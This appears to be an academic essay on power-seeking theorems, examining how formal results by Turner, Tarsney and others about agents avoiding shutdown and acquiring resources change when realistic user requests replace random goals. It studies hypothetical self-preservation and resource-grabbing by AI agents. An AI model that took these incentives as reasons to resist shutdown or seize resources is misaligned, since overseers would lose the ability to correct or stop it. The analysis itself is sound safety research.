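# Whether realistic distributions of user requests weaken power-seeking conclusions

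## What does it mean to say that most goals reward seeking power?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that many different final goals call for the same means. Someone who wants to build a hospital and someone who wants to corner the silver market both need money, and both need to stay alive. Writers on AI safety apply this reasoning to AI agents, which are programs that choose actions to achieve a goal. If more computing power, money or time in operation helps with almost any goal, then a capable agent has a reason to acquire these things whatever its goal is, and to resist anyone who would switch it off. Several researchers have turned the thesis into theorems about "most" goals. But people ask AI systems for particular things, often small ones, that are not a sample of all possible goals, and critics doubt that the conclusion holds for these requests.

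A user's request now comes close to being an AI agent's goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes "language agents": a user states an objective in ordinary words, a language model plans how to achieve it, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and revises it as results come in. Such agents already deploy software and work through long tasks on the web. The benchmark in *Instrumental Choices* (2026) measures how readily they break a user's instructions by taking shortcuts to finish a task.

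### The thesis in Omohundro and Bostrom

Steve Omohundro set out the idea in a 2008 paper, *The Basic AI Drives*. His standard example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) works through this example at length. An unplugged robot wins no games, so the robot has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. It also runs on computing power and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to get both, by breaking into computers and robbing banks if nothing in its goal counts against that. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and says an agent will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them.

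His later and shorter version, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), makes a second condition easier to see. There, the advice to seek resources holds if the goal is good chess and the extra resources would improve the play. Much of the later argument about user requests depends on this second condition, that extra resources would help. That is plausible for chess, where a deeper search finds better moves, but it fails almost at once for a request to correct the spelling in a letter.

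The usual wording of the thesis comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. His candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals unaltered, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He applies the argument to modest goals too. An agent with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that all met the specification. Each check would add less than the one before, but the agent would have no reason to stop as long as checking didn't require it to give up anything it valued more. The argument depends heavily on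 that condition, and Bostrom concedes elsewhere in the paper that agents that can't easily acquire or use resources may often find the effort not worth making.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's formulation conflates two claims. The first is that certain means would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will pursue those means, which does not follow because agents usually care about more than one thing. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. He argues that predicting an agent will disempower humanity requires a still stronger claim about how much power it will pursue and how much it will harm others to get it. The formal results below concern what would be best for an agent that fully optimises a single goal, so they bear much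 more directly on whether power is useful than on whether agents will seek it.

Any actual agent has particular goals, but a claim about "most goals" can help predict its behaviour when we don't know what they are. Bostrom offers convergence as a way to make predictions when one knows almost nothing about an agent's final goals. For cases where the designers have succeeded in giving the agent a goal, he lists a more direct method, which is to find out what goal they wanted it to have. Tarsney makes the ignorance explicit. He imagines an agent with "randomly generated" goals, where every outcome is equally likely to be the one the agent values highly, and asks what such an agent would probably do. The random goal represents a goal we don't know. Records of what users ask for matter to the argument because they would replace some of that ignorance with information.

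### A request as a reward function

Quantifying "most goals" requires a model of agents and goals. The usual model comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which uses Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward). The world has a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the next state, possibly with some element of chance. A reward function assigns a number to every state.

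For example, a toy office assistant can move from its starting state to any of three others. In *report*, the user's screen shows a finished report; in *spreadsheet*, it shows a finished spreadsheet; in *off*, the assistant has shut down. From *report* or *spreadsheet*, the assistant can stay or switch to the other at each step. It can't leave *off*, and to keep the calculations simple, it can enter *off* only from the starting state.

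A user's request then becomes a reward function. "Write the report" assigns 1 to *report* and 0 to everything else. A user who prefers the spreadsheet but would accept the report might assign 1 to *spreadsheet* and 0.6 to *report*. "Close down for the night" assigns 1 to *off*.

A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so a reward of 1 is worth γ after one step and γ² after two. If γ is 0.9 and the user requests a report, an agent already in *report* can stay there forever and collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. An agent in *spreadsheet* gets nothing at first, then switches to *report* and collects 9. An agent in *off* collects 0. These totals are the optimal values of the three states, meaning the most discounted reward an agent could collect from each state under that reward function.

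People attach limits to their requests that they never state, and those limits are lost in translation to a reward function unless the function includes them. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) retells a thought experiment by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in which an agent tasked with proving a mathematical conjecture turns the whole planet into computing hardware. The agent may well know that people would object, but its objective covers only the proof.

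Reward also plays a different role in the model than in practice. The agent in the model maximises it, whereas developers use it as a training signal, and a trained system need not end up pursuing it. Turner came to regard this gap as serious. In May 2023 he added a note to his blog post on the result, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to want what people want them to want. The mathematics is still the clearest statement of what "most goals" could mean, and the dispute over requests largely uses its terms.

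### POWER

Turner and colleagues start from a view they find in the philosophical literature, that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Optimal value measures how well an agent placed in a given state could achieve one goal. Averaging it over many goals therefore gives a measure of power, and an average needs weights. A goal distribution supplies them: it assigns a probability to the different reward functions. With two corrections, the result is the quantity they call POWER. For a state s,

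POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V(s) − R(s) ]

Here R is a reward function drawn from the goal distribution, R(s) is the reward it gives to s itself, V(s) is the optimal value of s under R, and E is the average over all the draws. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and had no control over the reward for being there. The discount weights on all later steps, γ + γ² + γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The fraction in front divides by this sum, turning the total into an average reward per step, which stays finite.

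Turner and colleagues compute POWER for a small diagram of abstract states, and the office assistant example reproduces the relevant part of it. Here each state's reward is an independent random number, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. An agent in *off* collects R(*off*) at every step. Calculating POWER involves subtracting the first of these rewards and rescaling the rest, which leaves R(*off*). The average of R(*off*) is 1/2, so the POWER of *off* is 1/2.

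From *report*, the best plan is to settle in whichever of the two working states has the higher reward. The same subtraction and rescaling leave the larger of R(*report*) and R(*spreadsheet*). Two independent draws both fall below x with probability x², so the larger has density 2x, and its average is the integral of 2x² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. Both *report* and *spreadsheet* therefore have a POWER of 2/3.

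No state in this calculation is better than any other on average, so the whole gap between 1/2 and 2/3 comes from being able to pick the better of two states once the goal is known. Each extra option of this kind therefore adds less than the one before. The starting state, from which all three states are one step away, has a POWER of 3/4, and a state with ten lasting options would have 10/11. An option the agent cannot keep is also worth less than one it can. The original diagram includes a state whose only neighbour sends the agent back after one step. For a patient agent (γ close to 1), that state's POWER is about 0.58, between the shutdown state and the state with two lasting options.

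In this vocabulary, an action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Opening the report therefore seeks more POWER than shutting down. This roughly fits ordinary usage, but the term is very mild, since it applies in the same sense to an assistant that stays on to finish a spreadsheet and to one that takes over a data centre.

The figures also depend on the goal distribution. If every user asked the assistant to shut down for the night, *off* would have a POWER of 1 and the working states would have a POWER of 0.

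### Counting goals and averaging values

Besides POWER, Turner and colleagues use optimality probability, which is the probability, over the goal distribution, that an action is the best one to take in a given state. At the assistant's starting state, the best action is to go to the state with the highest reward and stay there. With independent uniform rewards, each of the three states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so each action has an optimality probability of 1/3. Shutting down is therefore best for a third of the goals, and staying in operation, in one of the two working states, is best for two thirds. This is the simplest sense in which "most goals" favour keeping an agent running. The general theorems give similar results without assuming uniform rewards, by comparing each reward function with versions that reshuffle its rewards among the states.

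Optimality probability counts the goals for which an action is best, while POWER averages value across goals. Multiplying all of one goal's rewards by a thousand doesn't change its best action, so the count stays the same, but that goal now weighs a thousand times as much in the average. A goal that gains only slightly from an action also adds as much to the count as a goal that gains everything from it. For example, Bostrom's paperclip maker gains very little from one more check, but if resources are free, acquiring them is still its best action. Turner and colleagues liken optimality probability to a median and POWER to a mean, and the two can rank actions differently.

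### The dispute over requests

People's requests to AI systems do not resemble draws from a uniform distribution. Assuming that they do is harmless in a toy world of three states, but a realistic model has an enormous number of states, and independent draws would give each possible arrangement of the world a value unrelated to the others. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find ones that give no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

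The critics go further and replace the uniform distribution with the request distribution, meaning how often users make each kind of request. Most of the weight then falls on ordinary requests, such as translating an email, which an agent can meet almost as well with few resources as with many. For these goals, the optimal value of a resource-rich state is barely higher than that of a poor one, so the incentive to seek power should shrink to almost nothing. The reply is that some requests are ambitious, meaning that success depends strongly on having many resources. Thorstad discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a request to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Such requests may be rare, but if success on one is valuable enough, it can outweigh thousands of translated emails and restore the incentive. That reply relies on averaging values, as POWER does. If we count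 goals instead, an ambitious request that makes up one in ten thousand counts for only that share, however valuable success would be. The result then depends on whether the other 9,999 requests benefit slightly from extra resources or not at all, and on how hard those resources are to get.

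## How far does formal power depend on which goals are averaged?

Changing which goals are averaged can reverse a ranking of states by POWER. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of a distribution that rewards only shutdown. Some comparisons between states, however, have the same result under every distribution.

The office assistant has examples of both kinds. Suppose each user wants exactly one of the three results and assigns 1 to it and 0 to the others. A share q of users want the assistant to shut down, and the rest want the report or the spreadsheet. In *off*, the assistant satisfies only the users who wanted a shutdown, so the POWER of *off* is q. In *report*, it can satisfy everyone else, so the POWER of *report* is 1 − q. The starting state has a POWER of 1 for every q because all three results are one step away.

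So *report* has more POWER than *off* when fewer than half of users ask for a shutdown, and less when more than half do. The starting state always has at least as much POWER as either, tying with *off* only if everyone asks for a shutdown and with *report* only if nobody does.

### When one position offers everything another does

The starting state can't fall behind because it offers everything that *off* and *report* offer. More generally, suppose that every future course of events open to the agent in position B is also open to it in position A. Whatever the goal, an agent in A can copy the plan that would have been best from B, so it does at least as well. The difference in POWER is

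POWER(A) − POWER(B) = Σ w(R) × g(R)

where w(R) is the weight of goal R in the distribution and g(R) is what that goal gains, per step, from A's extra options. No weight is negative and no gain is negative, so the sum can't be negative either. No goal distribution puts B ahead.

A distribution can still shrink the gap. If 99% of requests gain nothing from the extra options and the other 1% gain 0.5 each, the gap is 0.005. If no request gains anything, the gap is zero. Critics who appeal to modest requests can therefore show at most, with this argument, that an agent is indifferent to having more power, not that it prefers having less. An indifferent agent has no reason to turn down power it can get without giving anything up.

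Gaining power usually requires some sacrifice, though, and even a small one can change which action is optimal for most goals. In an appendix example, Turner and colleagues let the agent choose between a position with three places to settle and a position with only two of those three. For a very patient agent with independent uniform rewards, the POWER of these positions is 3/4 and 2/3. Yet moving to the richer position is optimal for only a third of goals. For the other two thirds, the best place to settle is one of the shared places, which the agent reaches a step sooner through the poorer position. The richer position is still better on average, because goals best served by the extra place gain at every later step, while the detour delays the others by only one step.

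Risk works in a similar way. Tarsney describes an agent that can accept a weaker position or gamble on a stronger one, with a probability p of getting a bad outcome instead. Suppose the weaker position is worth V₀ to the agent, the stronger one V₁ and the bad outcome 0. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − p) × V₁ is greater than V₀, or equivalently if p is below 1 − V₀/V₁. If extra resources would raise the chance of meeting a request from 99% to 99.9%, the agent should accept a risk of at most 0.9%. If they would raise it from 10% to 60%, the agent should accept any risk up to 83%. The agent has reason to prefer the stronger position in both cases, but only the second justifies a large risk.

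### When the options differ

Either *report* or *off* can rank higher, depending on the goal distribution, because each leads to something the other doesn't. A comparison like this can change even if the distribution favours no particular state, because the general spread of rewards also matters. Turner and colleagues give an environment with two routes that are equally likely to be optimal when each state's reward is an independent uniform draw. If each reward is instead the larger of two uniform draws, so that high rewards are more common, one route becomes slightly more likely to be optimal, with a probability of at most about 54%.

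The list of states matters too, because it determines which goals can be averaged. Thorstad illustrates this with the Dreamland Problem. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, among which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. In the office example, ten such states and independent uniform rewards would give Dreamland a POWER of 10/11, well above the 2/3 of *report*. For most goals, the assistant's best choice would then be to enter Dreamland.

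Thorstad sees a dilemma for the theorems. If agents would prefer Dreamland, engineers could remove the danger by building one. If agents would treat all the dream states as much the same, which he finds more plausible, then the number of states is a poor guide to their behaviour, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown loses its support. Realistic requests fit the second case, because users don't care which sheep the assistant is counting. A request therefore assigns the same reward to all ten states, so they count as one state, whose POWER is back to 1/2 if the shared reward is drawn uniformly.

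Turner answers a related objection, that a modeller can get any result by splitting states, in *MDPs are not subjective*, a post on his website. For example, if a student describes every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the model includes the blog, then each sequence of actions leads to a different state and all states can end up with equal POWER. Turner replies that the modeller has no such freedom, because the states are fixed by the task's dynamics and by how the agent encodes observations and actions. To say that the screen on which a ghost kills Pac-Man is really an astronomical number of different screens would be to make a false factual claim about the encoding. He accepts that if the claim were true, optimal policies would tend to head for the ghost.

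His reply covers imaginary states but not Dreamland's, which a designer could build. It also doesn't settle how much weight each goal should get. A language agent that keeps a full written record of its steps is fairly similar to the student with the blog. If each possible record had its own independent reward, an agent that could always keep writing would have no more options after one sentence than after another. But users mostly care about the result, so many records earn nearly the same reward for a given request. Some positions then become more useful than others, but only because of an assumption about what people want.

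### What holds for almost any random goal

Tarsney asks how much a ranking by power can predict with almost no information about goals. He replaces the endless stream of rewards with a decision tree. The agent chooses at some points, chance determines what happens at others, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A plan for the whole tree produces a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. The agent's goal is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1. The agent picks the available lottery with the highest expected utility, and a position's power depends on which lotteries it makes available.

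A random goal is a utility function drawn from a distribution that meets three conditions:

- It is symmetric: swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely goal, so the distribution favours no outcome in advance.
- It is regular: it gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions, so it rules out no kind of goal.
- It is almost surely non-uniform: the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero, because such an agent would have no goal to speak of.

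Tarsney requires his results to hold for every distribution that meets the conditions, without assuming that utilities are independent or uniformly spread. He calls a ranking of positions weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the higher with probability 1. He then tests four ways of ranking positions by power. The last column of the table lists the main conditions his proofs depend on.

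| Kind of power | What the stronger position offers | Convergence | Conditions used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the weaker one offers, and others | Strict | Regularity |
| Interiority | Room to improve on the weaker one's lotteries in every direction | Absolute | Non-uniformity |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | Weak | Symmetry |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | Strict | Symmetry and regularity |

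Inclusion repeats the free-superset argument. The stronger position can't be worse for any goal, and regularity ensures that it is better for a set of goals with positive probability. Interiority makes the stronger position better for every goal on which some outcome is better than another, because the agent can take whatever lottery it would have chosen in the weaker position and shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Tarsney suggests that more money, energy or computing power might have this effect.

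Relabelling lets us compare positions that lead to different outcomes, but it weakens the results. In one of his examples, going up leads to outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries, with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the labels of outcomes 1 and 2, the lottery from going up becomes one of the two from going down, so going down confers more power by permuted inclusion. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and one with the opposite preference goes down. Under symmetry these preferences are equally likely, so the additional option doesn't make the agent more likely to go down than up.

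User requests heavily favour some outcomes and leave out most conceivable goals, so they are neither symmetric nor regular. Both permuted results therefore no longer apply if we replace random goals with requests. Inclusion still holds in its weak form, because no request makes the larger set of lotteries worse. Interiority still holds for every request that makes some outcomes better than others, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. It doesn't apply if the weaker position already lets the agent bring about some outcome with certainty, as when the agent is sure to fulfil an ordinary request, because no other position can improve on that lottery in every direction.

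Tarsney thinks inclusion covers some of the standard examples of instrumental goals. Free information never reduces what an agent can do, because the agent can ignore it. Survival doesn't either, because a destroyed agent is left only with the lottery that follows from doing nothing, and a surviving agent could also do nothing. He grants that this involves some idealisation, which matters for requests because he counts an idle machine and a switched-off one as the same outcome, while a user who has asked for a shutdown sees them as different.

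A goal can also concern the agent's own conduct. Tarsney discusses agents that are averse to seeking power and suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an attraction to seeking power is just as likely as an aversion. That symmetry is doubtful for user requests, because people have ordinary reasons to tell an assistant not to spend their money or exceed its permissions, and few reasons to want it to gather resources as an end in itself.

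The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has objected that results of this type are close to trivial, because an ability with no drawbacks is useful by definition. Tarsney answers that we can also learn something from them about the drawbacks and risks an agent would accept. But he concedes that real options will rarely, if ever, be related by inclusion or interiority, because nearly every action rules something out. Thorstad reports another of Gallow's arguments, that even disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

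### Why no complete ranking works

Inclusion and interiority leave many pairs of positions unranked, so a single number for the power of any position would be useful. Tarsney considers one such measure, the highest probability the agent could give to an event, averaged over all possible events. His Proposition 5 shows that no measure, including this one, can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents tend to choose.

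The proof compares two positions, illustrated here with ten outcomes. In the *exclude* position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine with a probability of 1/9 each. In the *favour* position, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/4, leaving the other nine with 1/12 each.

An "easy to please" agent assigns utility 1 to nine outcomes and 0 to the tenth. With *exclude* it can rule out the bad outcome and get an expected utility of 1. With *favour* it can't bring the probability of the bad outcome below 1/12, so it gets 11/12 and therefore prefers *exclude*. A "hard to please" agent assigns utility 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest. It chooses *favour*, which gives it an expected utility of 1/4, compared with 1/9 from *exclude*.

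A distribution over only easy-to-please goals is symmetric if each outcome is equally likely to be the bad one. It isn't regular, but spreading a tiny amount of probability over all other goals makes it regular. A random agent will then almost certainly choose *exclude*. If we do the same with hard-to-please goals, a random agent will almost certainly choose *favour*. A complete ranking has to put one position above the other or rank them equal, and in each case its prediction is wrong for at least one of these distributions.

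More specific assumptions settle the comparison. If the ten utilities are independent uniform draws, *favour* is worth more on average (25/44, or about 0.568) than *exclude* (6/11, or about 0.545). If the population contains only the two extreme types, the result depends on the mix. Hard-to-please agents gain 5/36 from *favour*, while easy-to-please agents gain only 3/36 from *exclude*, so the average is higher for *exclude* only if more than five eighths of agents are easy to please. A simple count of agents puts *exclude* ahead whenever more than half are easy to please.

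An ordinary request can have a goal that is hard to please. Almost no string of letters is a correct translation of a given email, so a request for one is very hard to please over all possible texts. It is still an ordinary, modest request because a capable agent can produce one of the few acceptable texts with hardly any resources. Whether a goal is easy to please depends on how it values the outcomes, but whether it is modest also depends on what the agent can already do. We would therefore need data on both properties to infer which kinds of power an agent would want and how much.

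### Near-absolute power

Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such an agent can produce every possible lottery, so no other position could serve its goal better, whatever that goal is. In the ten-outcome example, both types of agent would get an expected utility of 1. Expected utility also changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so a position close to absolute power is almost as attractive. Instrumental convergence is therefore more informative about agents that could gain absolute or near-absolute power than about AI agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for that much and pursuing power is usually very risky.

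Absolute power is the best position for every goal, but some goals would gain much more from it than others. Tarsney notes that an agent may not be tempted to seek power if its prospects are already very good or if seeking power has serious downsides. Agents with modest goals usually have very good prospects already. In the gamble described earlier, absolute power is worth 1, so the agent should accept a risk of disaster only if it is below 1 − V₀. An agent with a 99.9% chance of translating an email correctly should therefore accept only a risk below 0.1%, while an agent with a 5% chance of curing a disease should accept any risk below 95% if the cure is its only goal.

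What counts as absolute power also depends on which outcomes are in the model. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each has absolute power over the order in Tarsney's sense, and none has taken anything from the others. Similarly, an assistant asked to correct the spelling in a letter already has near-absolute power over the only outcomes that the request distinguishes, so control over the rest of the world would add almost nothing.

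## Do the theorems survive when only plausible goals count?

Several of Tarsney's predictions depend on random goals that favour no outcome in advance, but user requests favour some outcomes. Turner and colleagues try to avoid this problem by not choosing a goal distribution. They start from any reward function, reshuffle its rewards among the states, and count how many of the resulting versions, which together form the function's orbit, favour each action.

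### Counting the versions of a goal

One user of the office assistant assigns 1 to *spreadsheet*, 0.6 to *report* and 0 to *off*. There are six ways to assign these numbers to the three states. Shutting down is best in the two assignments that give *off* the 1, and staying on is best in the other four. Any three different numbers give the same count. If some numbers are equal, some assignments may be ties, but shutting down is still the sole best choice in at most half as many assignments as staying on.

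A goal distribution has an orbit too. Suppose each user wants exactly one result, with 80% wanting a shutdown, 15% the report and 5% the spreadsheet. The POWER of *off* is then 0.8 and that of *report* is 0.2. Reshuffling the three shares among the results gives the six distributions in the orbit. In two of them, 80% of users want a shutdown, and *off* has more POWER than *report*. In the other four, at most 15% want a shutdown, and *report* has more POWER.

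Proposition 6.6 of the paper generalises this count. Suppose that the useful things an agent can do from state A include, after some states swap labels, a copy of everything useful it can do from state B. Then for every goal distribution with bounded rewards, and at every discount rate, state A has the higher POWER in at least as many reshuffled versions of the distribution as state B does. In the proof, the relabelling turns each version where B has the higher POWER into one where A does, and it never turns two versions into the same one, so the versions that favour B can't outnumber those that favour A.

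Corollary 6.14 concerns agents that maximise their average reward per step and so ignore anything temporary. For any state where such an agent could stay forever, the agent is more likely to end up elsewhere than there in at least half of the versions. An agent can't leave shutdown, so to end up elsewhere it has to avoid shutdown entirely. But the corollary applies equally to a finished report, since most versions don't have the assistant end up in *report* either. The only difference is that the assistant can pass through *report* on its way to another state.

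Both results remain true when we know exactly what the agent's goal is, but then they don't help us predict what it will do. If every user wants a shutdown, most reshuffled versions of that distribution still favour staying on, but the assistant shuts down. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that counting gives every version equal weight, although people may be likelier to specify some than others. They also caution that the results don't prove that a superintelligent agent would seek power. In the office example, we could use a log of requests to identify which of the six distributions is the real one, and it would no longer matter what most of the six favour.

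### Decisions that a new goal can redirect

The counting argument doesn't need an optimal agent. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), consider any procedure that takes some input, such as a reward function, and makes a choice. They call it retargetable if reshuffling the input can switch the choice from a small set of outcomes to a larger one. One of their examples works like a dial with six settings, where setting 1 produces one choice. Swapping setting 1 with any of the other five produces the alternative, so five of the six settings lead to the alternative. The theorem doesn't cover a procedure that makes the same choice whatever the input, because it can't be redirected.

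Turner and Tadepalli's longest example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys, swords and other items from rooms full of traps. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could send it anywhere else. An algorithm that explores better can learn to fetch the sword from a later room. If a designer's rewards keep that agent in the first room, where the key is, swapping the key's reward with the sword's makes it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because a method is useful to the extent that it can train agents for many different tasks.

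A general-purpose assistant fits this description well. A user can direct it to a different outcome by typing a different request, so the request can serve as the input. The theorem then depends on which requests count as possible inputs.

### Objectives built from features

Turner later addressed that problem in work on realistic objectives. In a world with a trillion states, nobody can choose a separate reward for each one. People reward things they can observe, such as dots eaten in Pac-Man, touchdowns or a solved Rubik's cube, and states that share these features get the same reward. Most reshuffled versions of such a reward function assign rewards without any such rule, so no designer would write them.

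One of his small maps shows that features can make the result stronger. From a central start, an agent can go left, where there are two places to settle, or right, where there are three. If every place has its own reward, the theorem guarantees that at least half the versions of any goal favour going right. The left side has a triangle, and the right side has a circle and a star. If the reward instead depends only on the shape the agent is standing on, a goal is just three weights, one for each shape. Whenever the triangle has the highest weight, swapping that weight with the circle's or the star's makes right the better direction, so the guarantee rises to two thirds.

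The result fails in another map, where the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's two coordinates. Going left leads to (−1, 0) and then to (−1, −1), while going right leads to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1). With weights of −1 and −2, (−1, −1) is worth 3 and the best place on the right is worth −1. If we swap the weights, (−1, −1) is still worth 3 and the best place on the right is worth −2, so both versions favour left. The theorem does not apply because no relabelling of the two coordinates turns the left-hand places into the right-hand ones, even though the map looks symmetrical.

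Defining reward over features can also remove a tendency that looked overwhelming. If the reward depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead, surviving is optimal for half the versions of the reward function and dying for the other half, even where counting individual states favored surviving by a thousand to one.

The range of things a goal may depend on matters for the same reason. In a scaled-down version of another of Turner's examples, an agent first chooses whether to switch itself off. If it does, its screen shows "off" whatever it does next. If it stays on, it makes ten more moves, each flipping one of four pixels on a screen that starts blank.

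| What the goal may depend on | Distinct outcomes after switching off | Distinct outcomes after staying on | Versions that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final screen | 1 | 8 | At least 8/9 |
| The whole sequence of screens | 1 | 1,048,576 | All but about one in a million |
| The screens and the agent's own moves | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | As many as favour switching off |

The agent and its environment are the same in every row. Changing only the list of admissible goals shifts the tendency to remain switched on from strong to nearly universal to absent.

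Turner's example from the strategy game StarCraft II uses an objective closer to one that someone might really set. The agent's reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end of the game. If every weight is zero, the agent learns nothing. If every weight is negative, it learns to throw its resources away, after which it is indifferent to losing. If any weight is positive, it learns to gather as much of that resource as it can, which requires staying alive. We can see this without reshuffling anything, because any positive weight has the same effect. The conclusion depends on which weights a designer would plausibly choose.

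### Which reshuffled requests would a user make?

Turner and Tadepalli state the general condition. Let P be the set of plausible goals. Let A be the outcomes an agent can still reach if it gives up its options, and B the larger set it can reach by keeping them. Suppose that for every goal in P that favours A, there are n reshufflings such that:

- every resulting goal favours B;
- every resulting goal is also in P;
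- no resulting goal turns up twice, whichever original and reshuffling it came from.

Then, in every orbit, at least n times as many plausible versions favour B as favour A. The closure condition is the requirement that reshuffled goals stay in P. It held automatically in the original theorems because they allowed every reward function.

A set of user requests can satisfy the theorem's condition. If the office assistant's users ask for the report, the spreadsheet or a shutdown, swapping shutdown with either of the others gives another request on the list. Two of the three kinds of request favour staying on, as the theorem requires.

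The set of plausible goals is not closed under reshuffling once the extra options are things nobody asks for. Suppose an assistant can translate an email with the tools it has, or first take control of a hundred servers. The servers would make an enormous number of further outcomes possible, and most reshufflings put the highest reward on one of these, such as a hundred screens showing the email backwards. Hardly any of the reshuffled goals resemble a request a person would make. Closure also fails because requests tend to mix positive and negative weights. The user wants the work finished and would rather not pay much, wait long or find other files altered. Swapping the weights on finished work and money spent produces an instruction to spend as much as possible and finish nothing.

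Turner expected closure to hold in the appropriate situations because people's ways of specifying objectives are very expressive. A user could request any of the outcomes above in English, but the request distribution depends on what users actually type, and they may ask for almost none of the reshuffled goals.

The condition can also take account of how often each goal occurs. Suppose that, for each goal that favours A, the reshuffled versions together are at least k times as probable as the original. Since no version appears twice, adding these probabilities over all the goals shows that B is at least k times as likely to win as A. With 100 versions, each as likely as the original, k is 100, so (ignoring ties) B wins with probability at least 100/101. If each version is only a thousandth as likely as the original, k is 0.1 and the guaranteed probability falls to 1/11, or about 9%.

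Turner made a related argument about simple goals. Suppose each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its probability. A reshuffled goal needs only the original description plus a description of the reshuffling, so goals that favour power can't be vanishingly rare compared with the others. A critic pointed out that the description of the reshuffling may have to include a model of the whole environment, which takes well over a hundred bits even in a very simple case. A hundred bits would already reduce the guaranteed ratio of power-favouring goals to others to about one in 10³⁰. Turner considers this lower bound very loose, since many reshufflings would contribute, but its looseness doesn't establish that power-seeking goals are common.

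The theorem's guarantee usually no longer holds when only plausible goals count, but those goals could still encourage power-seeking. In StarCraft, for example, every plausible set of weights might reward gathering resources, whether or not the closure condition holds. Without the guarantee, the argument for power-seeking depends on facts about particular requests, such as how much better an agent could meet them with more resources.

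### Turner's second thoughts

Turner has since withdrawn much of his earlier interpretation of these results. His essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) explains his doubts about treating rewards as goals. It concerns a common family of training methods in which the reward for an attempt determines how the network's parameters change. He argues that reward acts more as a setting for how strongly to reinforce what the system has just done than as a description of its goals.

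He has added similar warnings to his posts on the theorems, including the one on realistic objectives. In 2024 he withdrew his endorsement of an earlier post on the "most goals" results because its speculation now seemed wrong to him, though he stands by its technical explanations. He has also conceded to a critic that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided, and he considers thousands of hours spent proving power-seeking theorems to have been misdirected. He thinks his paper with Tadepalli makes the same mistake less badly and might apply to realistic training processes.

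These warnings weaken any inference from a reward function to the aims of the system it trained. They apply less to treating a request as an input to a language agent, because the request arrives as text after training and can redirect the agent regardless of the role reward played in training. But they leave open whether the request is the agent's only aim, since the network may have picked up other tendencies in training that we couldn't find by reading a log of requests.

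### Thorstad on reshuffled values

Thorstad doesn't dispute the proofs, but he objects that reshuffled goals are "motivationally inert", since an agent acts on the values it has and not on rearrangements of them. His example is an agent that assigns a value of 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of two states in a room on the left, and 1 to each of two states in a room on the right. This agent shuts down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 1s produces a new agent that goes right, but the swap gives the original agent no reason to act differently.

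Thorstad thinks the theorems' defenders must therefore have something like luck in mind. The agent's values favour shutdown, but it could easily have had any rearrangement of them, and most rearrangements favour staying on. Thorstad replies that he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and that he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. He finds it implausible that a slightly different upbringing would have swapped the two values. Adding blackmail and murder, at −150 and −500, gives 24 arrangements, 18 of which rank some crime above helping her, but this does not raise his chance of becoming a criminal to three quarters.

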